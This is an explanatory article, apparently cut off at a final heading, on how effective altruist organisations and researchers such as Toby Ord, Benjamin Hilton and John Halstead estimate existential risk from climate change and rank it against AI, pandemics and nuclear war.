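# How effective altruist organisations assess existential risk from climate change

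## How effective altruists compare climate change with other problems

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the time and money they have. The philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill, introducing the *EA Handbook*, ask readers to stay open to every way of doing good and to use evidence to find the one with the biggest effect. Effective altruists therefore compare problems that most charities never compare, such as malaria and factory farming. Several effective altruist organisations have assessed how likely climate change is to end civilisation or cause human extinction. They consider it a grave problem, but they mostly rank it below artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war when judging where one more career or donation would do the most good.

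80,000 Hours gives career advice and publishes a list of the world's most pressing problems. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to donate part of what they earn from their companies. Giving What We Can runs a public pledge to donate a share of one's income and advises people on where to give. John Halstead, a former Founders Pledge researcher, has written his own long report on climate change and the long-term future.

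Effective altruists' rankings of problems are about what to do "on the margin". 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) explains that its list is for someone who wants to do more good given how the rest of society already spends its resources. A low place on the list doesn't mean that the world should spend less on the problem. Someone can consistently believe that climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction, that it does an enormous amount of harm, and that one more person or dollar would probably help more elsewhere.

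### What a risk estimate refers to

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Extinction risk covers only the first of these. If civilisation collapsed and the survivors never rebuilt it, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

The existential risk from any threat is at least as large as the extinction risk, and it may be far larger. Someone who puts the existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 could put the extinction risk close to that, or at 1 in a million if they think nearly all the danger lies in a collapse without recovery. Similarly, a low extinction risk does not imply a low existential risk. Even if some people would survive any plausible warming, they might not be able to rebuild.

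80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse for someone who counts only the present generation. Longtermists, who hold that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, would consider it vastly worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing. The first war would be the worst event in history, but an estimate of existential risk would leave it out because civilisation recovers.

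The direct risk from climate change is the chance that it causes extinction by itself, through heat, sea level rise or failed harvests. The indirect risk is the chance that it leads to extinction by making another threat, such as nuclear war, more likely or worse. For nuclear war, Benjamin Hilton, who has written on climate change for 80,000 Hours, estimates the direct risk at 1 in 10,000 and the indirect risk at 1 in 1,000, so confusing the two would produce a tenfold error.

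The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a similar distinction for climate change, though his estimates cover existential catastrophe, not just extinction. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he offered a "very rough" guess of 0.1% to 1% for climate change as a risk factor, compared with 0.1% for the direct risk. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, interprets the guess as percentage points of total risk. The guess is unusually broad because Ord imagined a century in which climate change wasn't an issue, and counted both the easing of international tension and the benefit of climate campaigners being free to work on other things.

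Indirect risks also can't simply be added across threats, because the same extinction can be counted twice. If drought helps start a nuclear war that kills everyone, that extinction belongs in both the nuclear total and the indirect climate total.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Even a perfect set of probabilities wouldn't tell anyone where to work. For that, effective altruists use a framework that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) first created. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the good that one extra person or dollar does into three factors:

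- **Scale:** good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- **Tractability** (80,000 Hours writes "solvability"): share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness:** percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. A problem that scores close to zero on any factor is therefore a poor choice, even if it scores well on the others. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example. It causes almost two thirds of global ill health and few institutes work on it directly, but many scientists think it is very hard to solve.

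Neglectedness matters because extra resources have diminishing returns, as people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, meaning each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. An extra $1 million raises a $10 million budget by 10% and a $10 billion budget by 0.01%. If two problems are equally large and doubling the budget would solve an equal share of each, the extra money does about a thousand times more good in the field with the smaller budget.

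Giving What We Can applies the same three factors to climate change but defines neglectedness by asking, "Is the problem getting the response it deserves?" This test is looser because a problem can receive hundreds of billions of dollars a year and still get less than it deserves. Much of the disagreement over climate change's score comes from people using different meanings of neglectedness.

Because problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scored each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. One point is therefore a factor of about three, and four points a factor of a hundred. 80,000 Hours added the three scores to get a total, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that AI scored over six points higher than health in the developing world on the 2016 list,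 making it more than a thousand times as promising.

### Scoring climate change

80,000 Hours published its original climate profile in spring 2016. The profile focused on what 80,000 Hours' *New report* described as the small chance that unmitigated emissions lead to very large temperature increases. In October 2019, a reader posted a critique and a proposed replacement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The critic argued against the profile's scores for neglectedness (2) and solvability (4), but didn't dispute the scale score and used 14 in the new version, so the original total was almost certainly 20.

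| Factor | 2016 profile | 2019 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 14: solving the problem is worth a 1% cut in extinction risk | 14 |
| Neglectedness | 2: $10 billion a year, or 100,000 full-time staff | 4: $1 billion a year, or 10,000 staff |
| Solvability | 4: doubling the effort solves 1% of the problem | 6: doubling the effort solves 10% |
| Total | 20 | 24 |

A scale score of 14 is consistent with other information about the profile. Aird multiplied two of the profile's figures and inferred that warming of more than 5°C would reduce humanity's future potential by an expected 0.1% to 2%, which corresponds to a score of roughly 12 to 14.6 on the rubric.

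The total scores can be converted back into an effect per person. With the 2016 scores, doubling the workforce removes 1% of a 1% risk. Spread across 100,000 people, that lowers existential risk by one in a billion per person, which matches the figure 80,000 Hours gives for a total of 20. With the 2019 scores, each person lowers it by one in ten million. The four extra points make climate work look a hundred times more valuable, and a four-point gap is where 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another. The critic's first draft gave neglectedness a score of 6. Thirteen days later the critic cut it to 4, which lowered the implied value of a climate career tenfold.

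The critic was probably wrong to raise climate change's score for neglectedness. The critic argued that the world would need to increase its efforts three- to fivefold to hold warming to 1.5°C, so further money could still do plenty of good. That may well be true, but 80,000 Hours defines neglectedness only by how much people already spend. A score of 4 stands for $1 billion a year, and the critic's own figure for climate finance was $463 billion. Room for more useful spending belongs under solvability, where the critic had also raised the score.

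80,000 Hours put spending on climate change at $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year. It then divided by ten because much of that money would have been spent anyway, did not address the extreme risks or was badly allocated. Its neglectedness score of 2 was, if anything, generous, because it matches the bottom of the reduced range, $10 billion, while the top, $100 billion, would have scored 0.

The critic's argument about solvability is better. Project Drawdown, a research group, had listed 80 ways of cutting emissions that would together cost $29.6 trillion between 2020 and 2050 and avoid nearly all the carbon dioxide the world would emit in that time if emissions stayed constant. Climate finance of $463 billion a year comes to $13.9 trillion over the same period. The extra money from doubling it would pay for almost half the list, so the critic considered a score of 6 (10% solved) conservative.

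This calculation is inconsistent because it doubles $463 billion, while the neglectedness score of 2 stands for $10 billion. Doubling $10 billion a year adds $0.3 trillion over three decades, about 1% of the cost, which gives a solvability of 4 and a total of 20. Doubling the full $463 billion gives a solvability of about 7.3, but neglectedness then falls to about −1.3, so the total is again 20. 80,000 Hours makes the same point in general terms: a different measure of effort should give roughly the same answer if it is used for both factors. The critic's evidence, applied consistently, therefore supports the old score. This result assumes that extra money cuts emissions at Drawdown's average price. A campaigner who changes national policy, or an engineer who makes a clean technology cheaper, might cut emissions at a far lower price.

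None of these numbers is very reliable. 80,000 Hours adopted the "share solved by a doubling" definition of solvability only in February 2017 (*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 2017), so it is unclear whether anyone had 1% in mind when the profile first came out. The organisation recommends taking the totals with "a lot of salt" and doubts that problems differ by the factors of 10,000 that the scores sometimes imply. Its current profile, *Climate change*, describes the factors in words and puts annual spending at probably more than $640 billion.

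### Toby Ord's estimates

The usual estimates of these risks come from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his best guesses of the chance that each will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The last column of the table converts each guess into a scale score on 80,000 Hours' rubric, assuming someone could remove the whole risk.

| Threat | Ord's estimate | Scale score |
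|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (systems whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 | 16 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 15 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 12 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 12 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |

Ord puts the total existential risk from all sources at about 1 in 6. He gives his figures as orders of magnitude and writes that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Existential risk includes outcomes other than extinction, so the figures can't be used as estimates of extinction risk.

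Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from climate change and the risk from engineered pandemics at about thirty times, and these differences are clear even with that much uncertainty. But he gives nuclear war the same probability as climate change, so his estimates alone can't justify ranking climate change fourth, behind nuclear war. Anyone who ranks it there needs either a different probability for one of the two or an argument that nuclear war is more neglected or more tractable.

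Other estimates differ on whether nuclear war or climate change is the greater risk. In Aird's database, 80,000 Hours' 2016 profiles imply a loss of future potential of 0.6% to 6% from nuclear war and 0.1% to 2% from climate change, so the ranges overlap. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong puts climate change higher, at 0.01% compared with 0.005% for nuclear war. Aird also warns that many of the estimators had seen one another's numbers, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence than it seems.

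Neglectedness looks like the more promising argument. 80,000 Hours counts $6–10 billion a year of philanthropic funding for climate change and about $1.6 trillion of climate finance in total. Ord said in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field. If the two risks were equal, this difference in funding would favour nuclear work, provided that outside money can influence nuclear-armed states at all.

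In the same talk, Ord discussed whether his risk estimates had changed. He gave no new numbers, saying that he had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far, but he did describe how the risks had shifted. He said nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, a likely new arms race and the loss of funding. The changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. Climate risk had fallen because emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios, and because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth eventually warms when carbon dioxide in the air doubles, and much of Ord's original worry came from the chance that it was very high. If he is right about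 these shifts, his estimates would now put the risk from nuclear war somewhat above that from climate change.

A commenter on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited* objected that Ord had not considered how much damage a given amount of warming would do. Between 2014 and 2022, the IPCC had come to expect severe impacts at lower temperatures, about a degree lower for some categories, which could cancel part of the good news about warming. The commenter was wary of the IPCC graphic used to support this point, and the objection weakens Ord's assessment that the risk is "down" rather than reversing it.

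Ord's more recent interviews have focused on AI. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) he called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now" than when he wrote the book, and in July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. Neither remark gives a new probability of catastrophe, and he doesn't seem to have published a revised table since 2020.

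## 80,000 Hours: its extinction estimate and its ranking

Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change covers every kind of existential catastrophe. In his 2022 climate profile for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton mostly addresses the narrower question of whether climate change could cause human extinction. He works out how much fossil fuel people could burn and how hot that would make the Earth, then asks whether anyone would survive.

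### How hot it could get

The IPCC estimates that the world's fossil fuels contain 18,635 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon, but people could never extract most of it. The highest estimate 80,000 Hours found of how much future technology could recover is 2,860 gigatonnes. Releasing about 3,000 gigatonnes would raise carbon dioxide in the air to around 2,000 parts per million (ppm), compared with 278 ppm before industrialisation and 415 ppm when Hilton wrote.

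Hilton expects this to cause about 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9°C by 2100. The 1 in 6 reflects the IPCC's uncertainty about how much warming each tonne of carbon causes. His central figure looks reasonable, because going from 278 to 2,000 ppm is about 2.85 doublings. At a climate sensitivity of 3°C per doubling, that gives roughly 8.5°C of eventual warming, some of it after 2100.

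The emissions are much harder to believe. Burning 2,860 gigatonnes of carbon by 2100 would mean emitting about 140 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide every year from now on. Total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment. Hilton himself calls the scenario extremely unlikely.

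He then looks for feedbacks that could add to the warming. Most models suggest that carbon dioxide emissions can't set off a runaway greenhouse effect like the one that dried out Venus. Methane frozen under the sea floor would probably escape over centuries or millennia, and thawing permafrost might add about 1°C.

Clouds are the bigger worry. In one modelling study, the clouds that shade large parts of the oceans broke up at about 1,300 ppm, which added 8°C of warming. Many scientists think the model is far too simple, but 80,000 Hours notes that they haven't reached a consensus. Hilton uses the study to set his worst case at about 13°C, although adding 8°C to the 6–7°C he expects from the emissions gives 14–15°C. In a footnote, he considers 15°C and concludes that the same arguments for survival apply.

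Burning all the recoverable fuel would also raise atmospheric CO2 well past 1,300 ppm. If people did that and the study were right, the clouds would break up. Hilton's view that 13°C is very unlikely therefore depends on doubting both that people will burn that much fuel and that the study is right.

### Why Hilton thinks people would survive

People can't cool themselves when the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, stays above 35°C. Some places would cross that limit at about 7°C of warming. At 12°C of warming, most of the land where people now live would be too hot to survive in on at least a few days each year. At 13°C, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in regions that are temperate today. 80,000 Hours still expects humanity to survive, because much of the Earth's land would stay habitable and people would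 have decades to move, improve their buildings and install air conditioning.

Hilton found no model of sea levels at 13°C, so he considered the case in which all the polar ice melts. Over centuries, the sea would rise by about 80 metres and flood fifty major cities, but the vast majority of land would stay above water. He cites Tokyo as evidence that people can adapt. It sank by four metres during the twentieth century, about as fast as the sea would rise in the IPCC's worst case. The example shows that adaptation is possible, but Tokyo is rich and four metres is only a twentieth of 80, so most places might not be able to afford it. Even so, the flooding wouldn't cause extinction, because so much land would remain.

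Crops are the weakest part of the argument. More than 10°C of warming would probably destroy farming in India and places with a similar climate. An expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours guessed that droughts and failed harvests at 13°C of warming would kill hundreds of millions of people. Hilton replies that some cold regions would become farmable and that farmers keep getting more productive.

The 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours quantifies that reply for about 5°C of warming. Crop yields have roughly tripled since 1961. If they tripled again and climate change cut the result by 30%, they would still be 2.1 times today's level. For 13°C, Hilton offers little beyond the expert's guess, under which billions of people would still survive.

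Hilton puts the direct risk of extinction at less than 1 in 1,000,000. If people would survive 13°C of warming, the steps of his argument imply a risk of about zero, so the figure is an allowance for warming far beyond what the models predict. He keeps the allowance small because the IPCC draws on several lines of evidence about climate sensitivity, which are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. He accepts that this is less reassuring for very high emissions, which are further from the conditions the IPCC had in mind.

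The profile gives no probability for a collapse without recovery, but Hilton thinks one is very unlikely. Even in the worst 1% of scenarios, he doubts that climate change would kill more than a billion people, and he expects the deaths to come gradually, which would make adapting easier. But he says it would be harder to rebuild after another disaster, such as a nuclear war, if the world had already burned its fossil fuels.

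Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus seem somewhat more worried about catastrophes short of extinction. According to figures cited by 80,000 Hours, they gave climate change a 2.16% chance of cutting the world's population by 10% by 2100, compared with 10.8% for nuclear war and 13.68% for pandemics.

### The indirect estimate

Hilton thinks most of the danger comes from climate change making other threats worse. Heat, floods and poor harvests could weaken governments and force people to migrate. In the worst case, they could contribute to a war between great powers, such as the US and China. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Kashmir, where water shortages might increase tension between India and Pakistan, although Hilton isn't sure this is right. Instability could also make it easier for terrorists to release a pathogen, and harder for countries to cooperate on AI.

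He puts the indirect extinction risk at about 1 in 10,000. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted higher figures from the profile in May 2022:

| | Quoted in May 2022 | Current profile |
|---|---|---|
| Direct risk | 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Indirect risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Indirect ÷ direct | 10 | 100 |

80,000 Hours presents the indirect risk as a multiple of the direct risk in both versions. The indirect risk was "at most an order of magnitude higher" in the earlier version and is "at most a few orders of magnitude higher" in the current one. But the direct figure fell at least a hundredfold, while the indirect figure fell only tenfold. With the old multiplier, the new indirect risk would have been 1 in 100,000. The chance of heat killing everyone also doesn't obviously determine how much climate change contributes to wars. The indirect figure is a judgement,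 and presenting it as a multiple of the direct risk adds no evidence for it.

A judgement can still be sensible, and in a forum comment Hilton checked this one against nuclear war. He gives nuclear war an indirect risk of 1 in 1,000 and thinks climate change accounts for much less than 10% of the chance of such a war. If its share is 1%, the calculation is:

1% × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in 100,000

Hilton found this "a bit small, but consistent" with 1 in 10,000. It is only a tenth of that total, so other threats would have to make up the rest. Great power war wouldn't add much, because he guesses that the existential risk from such a war is around 1 in 10,000, and a 1% share of that would be one in a million.

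AI risk could account for the difference. Hilton puts the risk from AI at about 1%. If climate change were responsible for 1% of that, it would add 1 in 10,000, as much as his whole indirect estimate. His total is very sensitive to how much climate change affects AI risk, but he doesn't estimate this effect. The profile says only that climate change would make a dangerous period less predictable. The check also uses existential risk, while the profile is about extinction, so the two numbers needn't match exactly.

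The lower indirect figure fits Hilton's other estimates better. 80,000 Hours considers climate change less than a tenth as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, a comparison that a reader quoted in May 2022. Hilton's direct and indirect figures for nuclear war add up to 11 in 10,000, which is eleven times his current figure for climate change but about the same as his old one. His 1% estimate for AI is a hundred times his current climate figure. Ord's estimates for AI and climate change are each ten times higher than Hilton's, so the ratio between them is the same.

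### The October 2024 reranking

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change from its "most pressing" problems to its "other pressing" problems, alongside global health, and moved factory farming into the top group. Its main reasons for moving climate change were that the problem had become less neglected and that extreme warming had become less likely. It still put the direct extinction risk from climate change below 1 in 1,000,000.

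The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, estimated climate finance at $640 billion a year for 2019/20. Its newer estimate was $1.265 trillion, more than 3,000 times the amount spent on addressing factory farming. The increase has a limited effect on the ranking. On 80,000 Hours' old scoring system, doubling the money spent on a problem lowers its neglectedness score by only 0.6 points, far less than a decisive four-point gap, and climate change was already much less neglected than the problems ranked above it.

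The fall in expected warming is a stronger reason, because both the direct and the indirect risk depend heavily on extreme temperatures. In 2014, the policies then in place were expected to lead to about 3.9°C of warming by 2100. By 2024, 80,000 Hours estimated 2.7°C, or 2.1°C if governments kept their pledges and targets. Technology contributed to the fall. Lithium-ion batteries had become 97% cheaper over three decades, and electric cars had gone from 4% to 18% of new car sales in three years.

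80,000 Hours also compared the likely death toll with other causes of death. The researcher R. Daniel Bressler projected 83 million extra deaths by 2100 with 4.1°C of warming, and 9 million with 2.4°C. The higher figure averages about a million a year, close to the 1.28 million people tuberculosis killed in 2022. Bressler counted only deaths from heat, so the true toll could be larger. Still, 80,000 Hours found the death tolls in the various projections roughly similar to those of major health problems, which is why it put climate change next to global health.

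Tractability counted in favour of climate change, because emissions provide a clear measure of success and some policies have worked very well. German subsidies, for example, helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020. 80,000 Hours decided that this advantage didn't make up for the differences in scale and neglectedness.

The indirect risks of climate change did not change 80,000 Hours' view either. Someone worried about great power war can work on it directly, by preventing accidental nuclear launches or improving relations between the powers. 80,000 Hours admits that cutting emissions might be a better way to prevent war, but it usually favours tackling a threat directly, especially when the indirect route is already well funded. Other problems have indirect effects too. Countries would find it easier to agree on emissions cuts in a more peaceful world, and less factory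 farming could mean fewer pandemics.

### Climate finance and warming since 2024

UN Climate Change counted an average of $1.9 trillion a year in climate finance in 2023 and 2024, up 32%, according to Climate Solutions News' *Global Climate Finance Hits $1.9tn a Year* (2026). These figures stop in 2024 and don't directly continue the ones 80,000 Hours used, which came from the Climate Policy Initiative. Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, found that public pledges to help developing countries had dropped by more than 70% in 2026. Those pledges are only one part of climate finance, but the drop makes it less certain that funding will rise steadily, as 80,000 Hours expects.

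The warming projections have improved less clearly. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), down from 3.1°C a year earlier. Changes in method account for 0.1°C of the fall. UNEP's October 2026 report still gives 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). If countries meet their pledges, the projection is 2.6°C, compared with 2.3–2.5°C in the 2025 edition.

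UNEP's 2024 projection was 0.4°C higher than the one 80,000 Hours used. That gap is a third of the 1.2°C improvement 80,000 Hours reported, so the size of the improvement depends partly on which projections are used. Emissions haven't clearly started to fall, although Carbon Brief reports that their growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since 2016. All these warming projections are far below the 7°C and 13°C in Hilton's worst cases.

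### The 2026 problem list

80,000 Hours reorganised its list again in June 2025. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes a single ranking that includes nuclear weapons under great power conflict, so nuclear war no longer has its own rank to compare with that of climate change.

In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours names three top problems that it considers nearly tied: losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. It then recommends work on great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change, in that order. Climate change is last, but 80,000 Hours considers every problem on the list far more pressing than most of what people work on.

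Rejecting longtermism wouldn't necessarily move climate change up 80,000 Hours' ranking. The organisation says that if it didn't hold its views on AI, existential risk and future generations, it would give higher priority to factory farming and global health. If it also gave no moral weight to animals, global health might come first. Someone focused on people alive today has to weigh climate change against malaria and tuberculosis, while someone focused on the long-term future has to weigh it against AI and pandemics.

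For AI, the career guide cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was over 5%. Benjamin Todd, the 80,000 Hours co-founder who wrote the chapter, thinks 5% is too low, whereas Hilton's estimate was about 1%. Even Hilton's figure is a hundred times his indirect estimate for climate change, so AI is the larger risk by either estimate.

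AI has become much less neglected, however. The 2022 profile cited spending of $10–50 million a year on reducing AI risk. The career guide gives a rough upper estimate of $1 billion for AI alignment and control (making AI systems act as intended, and limiting the damage if they don't), with about 1,000 people working on it. Counting only government and grant money, 80,000 Hours estimates spending at about $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion for climate change.

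The increase for AI may partly reflect a broader count, but it is far larger than the growth in climate finance over the same period. On this measure, climate change still gets about a hundred times as much money as AI alignment and control. The ratio used to be in the thousands or more, although that comparison included private climate finance. The case for putting AI first now depends more on the size of the risk.

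80,000 Hours is unlikely to revisit climate change soon. In April 2025 it decided to focus on helping the world handle advanced AI, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI. It warns that its views on those problems will probably go out of date.

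## Research for donors: Founders Pledge, John Halstead and Giving What We Can

John Halstead helped set up the Founders Pledge climate fund, but he wrote his main study of climate risk as research for William MacAskill's book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The study, *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), runs to more than 400 pages, and its 19 reviewers included several climate scientists. It estimates both the chance that climate change directly causes human extinction and the chance that climate change leads to an existential catastrophe through war.

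### How much warming Halstead expects

Halstead thinks current policies would most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming, close to UNEP's latest projection. He puts the chance of 4°C at around 5% and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%.

For the worst case, Halstead asks how much fossil fuel people could ever burn. Estimates of the recoverable carbon range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes. He has little confidence in them, partly because a researcher who produced several told him they involved many judgement calls. He therefore assumes 3 trillion tonnes, which is higher than any estimate he found and close to Hilton's worst case. Like Hilton, he expects burning all of it to cause about 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than about 9.6°C.

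Halstead finds it hard to imagine how people would burn that much. Much of the remaining coal is deep underground, and the only feasible way to extract it is to set fire to the seam and collect the gas. Engineers have tried for more than a century to make this commercially viable and have failed. Without it, only about 1.2 trillion tonnes of carbon are recoverable. People would burn the rest only if coal extraction improved dramatically while clean technologies, which already get far more support, improved very little. Even then, it would take about 400 years.

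### Halstead's direct risk models

The most plausible way for climate change to kill everyone is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapour traps so much heat that the oceans evaporate. Before that, the Earth would probably pass through a "moist greenhouse", in which the average surface temperature would be about 67°C, compared with 15°C today, and crops would die almost everywhere.

Halstead concludes from the modelling literature that runaway warming would need at least 3,000 ppm of carbon dioxide. He calculates that burning 3 trillion tonnes of carbon would raise the concentration to about 1,600 ppm, while Hilton puts it at around 2,000 ppm. The Earth's history also suggests that runaway warming is unlikely. About 56 million years ago, carbon dioxide was above 2,000 ppm and the planet was 17°C warmer than before industrialisation, but life survived. The sun has brightened slightly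 since then, but that adds only about 0.6°C.

One researcher still told him that burning all the fuel would carry a 10% chance of a moist or runaway greenhouse. He thinks this is too high but uses it anyway. His three models each multiply two probabilities:

| Route to extinction | Chance of enough emissions | Chance of extinction if so | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moist or runaway greenhouse | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |
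| Warming of about 10°C | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 million |
| Clouds break up, adding 8°C | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |

The last two rows are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that everyone would die if warming reached 10°C or if the clouds broke up, and Halstead doesn't believe either assumption. He thinks it would take more than 20°C of warming to completely destroy farming in the main food-producing regions. This is why he says he struggles to get the direct risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. The risk over the next hundred years would be lower, probably by a factor of ten or more.

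Halstead, who did some of the research for Ord's climate chapter, thinks Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is several orders of magnitude too high. However, he treats it as an estimate of extinction, whereas Ord meant any existential catastrophe. Part of the gap could therefore come from the risk that civilisation collapses and never recovers, which none of the three models includes. If the clouds did break up, Halstead would expect civilisation to survive, "albeit greatly diminished", in a hothouse climate that would last tens of thousands of years and make it harder to recover from any other disaster.

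The results also depend heavily on the chance that people burn all the fuel. Halstead assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of this if technology stagnated. A reviewer thought 1 in 100 was more plausible, which would raise the overall chance from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 50,000. The first two results would then become 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 300,000. Burning all the fuel would also take carbon dioxide past 1,200 ppm, the lowest level at which the clouds might break up. The chance of passing that level would therefore be at least 1 in 50,000, and the third result would be at least 1 in 100,000, the limit that Halstead struggled to exceed.

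Halstead's figure of 1 in 500,000 also leaves out a scenario he discusses at length, in which AI makes the economy grow by more than 10% a year and emissions grow with it. He considers such growth a real possibility this century but thinks it is unlikely to cause extreme warming. If it had a 10% chance of happening and then carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of people burning all the fossil fuel, that alone would add 1 in 100,000, five times his total. Halstead argues that in such a world AI would be a far greater danger than the climate, and that the best protection would be to give AI systems good goals. This is a good reason to rank AI above climate change, but it doesn't justify leaving the scenario out of the estimate.

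He also suggests that unknown errors in the models may roughly cancel out, because emissions could be preventing an ice age. Preventing an ice age would affect whether emissions make humanity safer overall, but it wouldn't make a runaway greenhouse any less likely.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged Halstead's figure for the carbon stored in permafrost. Halstead writes that it is about 1 trillion tonnes, but the paper he cites gives that figure for the top three metres of soil only. With deeper deposits, the paper's total is 1.3 to 1.6 trillion tonnes, and possibly 0.4 trillion more. The reader was right, but the correction probably doesn't change much, because Halstead bases his warming estimate on how much carbon the IPCC expects thawing ground to release per degree of warming, not on the total in the ground. For the emissions he considers most likely on current policies,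 he estimates up to 60 billion tonnes of extra carbon and about 0.1°C of extra warming. The reader also worried that the carbon could escape quickly as methane, which is harder to dismiss because the IPCC has low confidence in the timing and size of the release.

### Halstead's indirect risk model

The indirect model begins with damage to farming. Poor harvests make civil conflict more likely, and civil conflict makes war between states more likely. A great power war could then lead to an existential catastrophe, mainly through AI, engineered pandemics or unforeseen weapons. Halstead's best guess for the probability of the whole chain is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above 1 in 1,000.

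Halstead counts only wars between India and Pakistan and between India and China. The main causes of a war between the US and China would be Taiwan and China's growing power, and he doesn't see how climate change would affect either. India and Pakistan are more exposed to climate change, since about 40% of workers in each country are in agriculture, but he expects economic growth to outweigh the damage. In the economic models he trusts most, 4°C of warming leaves Indian incomes in 2100 8–15% lower than they would otherwise be, but still around 16 times today's. He accepts that the damage could be two to four times worse than these models suggest.

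His pessimistic estimate of 1 in 1,000 includes these assumptions:

- Climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan.
- Civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between them.
- Conflict between them accounts for 10% of the AI risk from great power war, 30% of the pandemic risk and 20% of the risk from other technologies.

The first assumption matches a study that estimates 2°C of warming would make civil conflict 50% more likely, since climate change would then cause a third of all civil conflict. Halstead thinks the study overstates the effect by at least a factor of two.

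Together, the first two assumptions imply that climate change is responsible for about 7% of the risk of an India–Pakistan war. If that war accounts for most of the danger, the total existential risk from great power war would have to be between 5% and 15% to produce a result of 1 in 1,000. Hilton guessed that this total risk was 1 in 10,000. With his figure and the same shares, the result would be between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 1.5 million.

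The result therefore depends most on the overall danger of great power war. The other inputs could increase it much less. If climate change caused all civil conflict in India and Pakistan, the pessimistic estimate would only triple, and if civil conflict caused every war between the two countries, it would rise fivefold.

Leaving out the US and China also matters a great deal. On the pessimistic assumptions, climate change adds about 0.7% to the AI risk from great power war through a possible India–Pakistan war. Halstead thinks nearly all the rest of that AI risk comes from a possible US–China war. If climate change caused 1% of the risk of a US–China war, it would add about 0.9%, more than it adds through India and Pakistan. He makes a good case that climate change is a minor cause of tension between the US and China, but a minor cause could easily account for 1%.

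Halstead warns that such models can create false precision and anchor readers on a number, even when the model is poor and nobody has scrutinised it. There is almost no research on many of the links. He published the numbers anyway because they show where people disagree, and because people who compare problems without numbers still make the same judgements. The model is useful for this, but its best guess of 1 in 100,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

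Like 80,000 Hours, Halstead thinks anyone worried about great power war should work on it directly. He ranks AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war above climate change on the margin because they are so much more neglected, and thinks this holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today. The forecasts he cites offer some support for this. Metaculus forecasters gave synthetic biology about a 7% chance of killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100. With 8 billion people, that implies at least 56 million expected deaths, compared with the 9 million heat deaths Bressler projected for 2.4°C of warming.

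### Why Founders Pledge focuses on extreme warming

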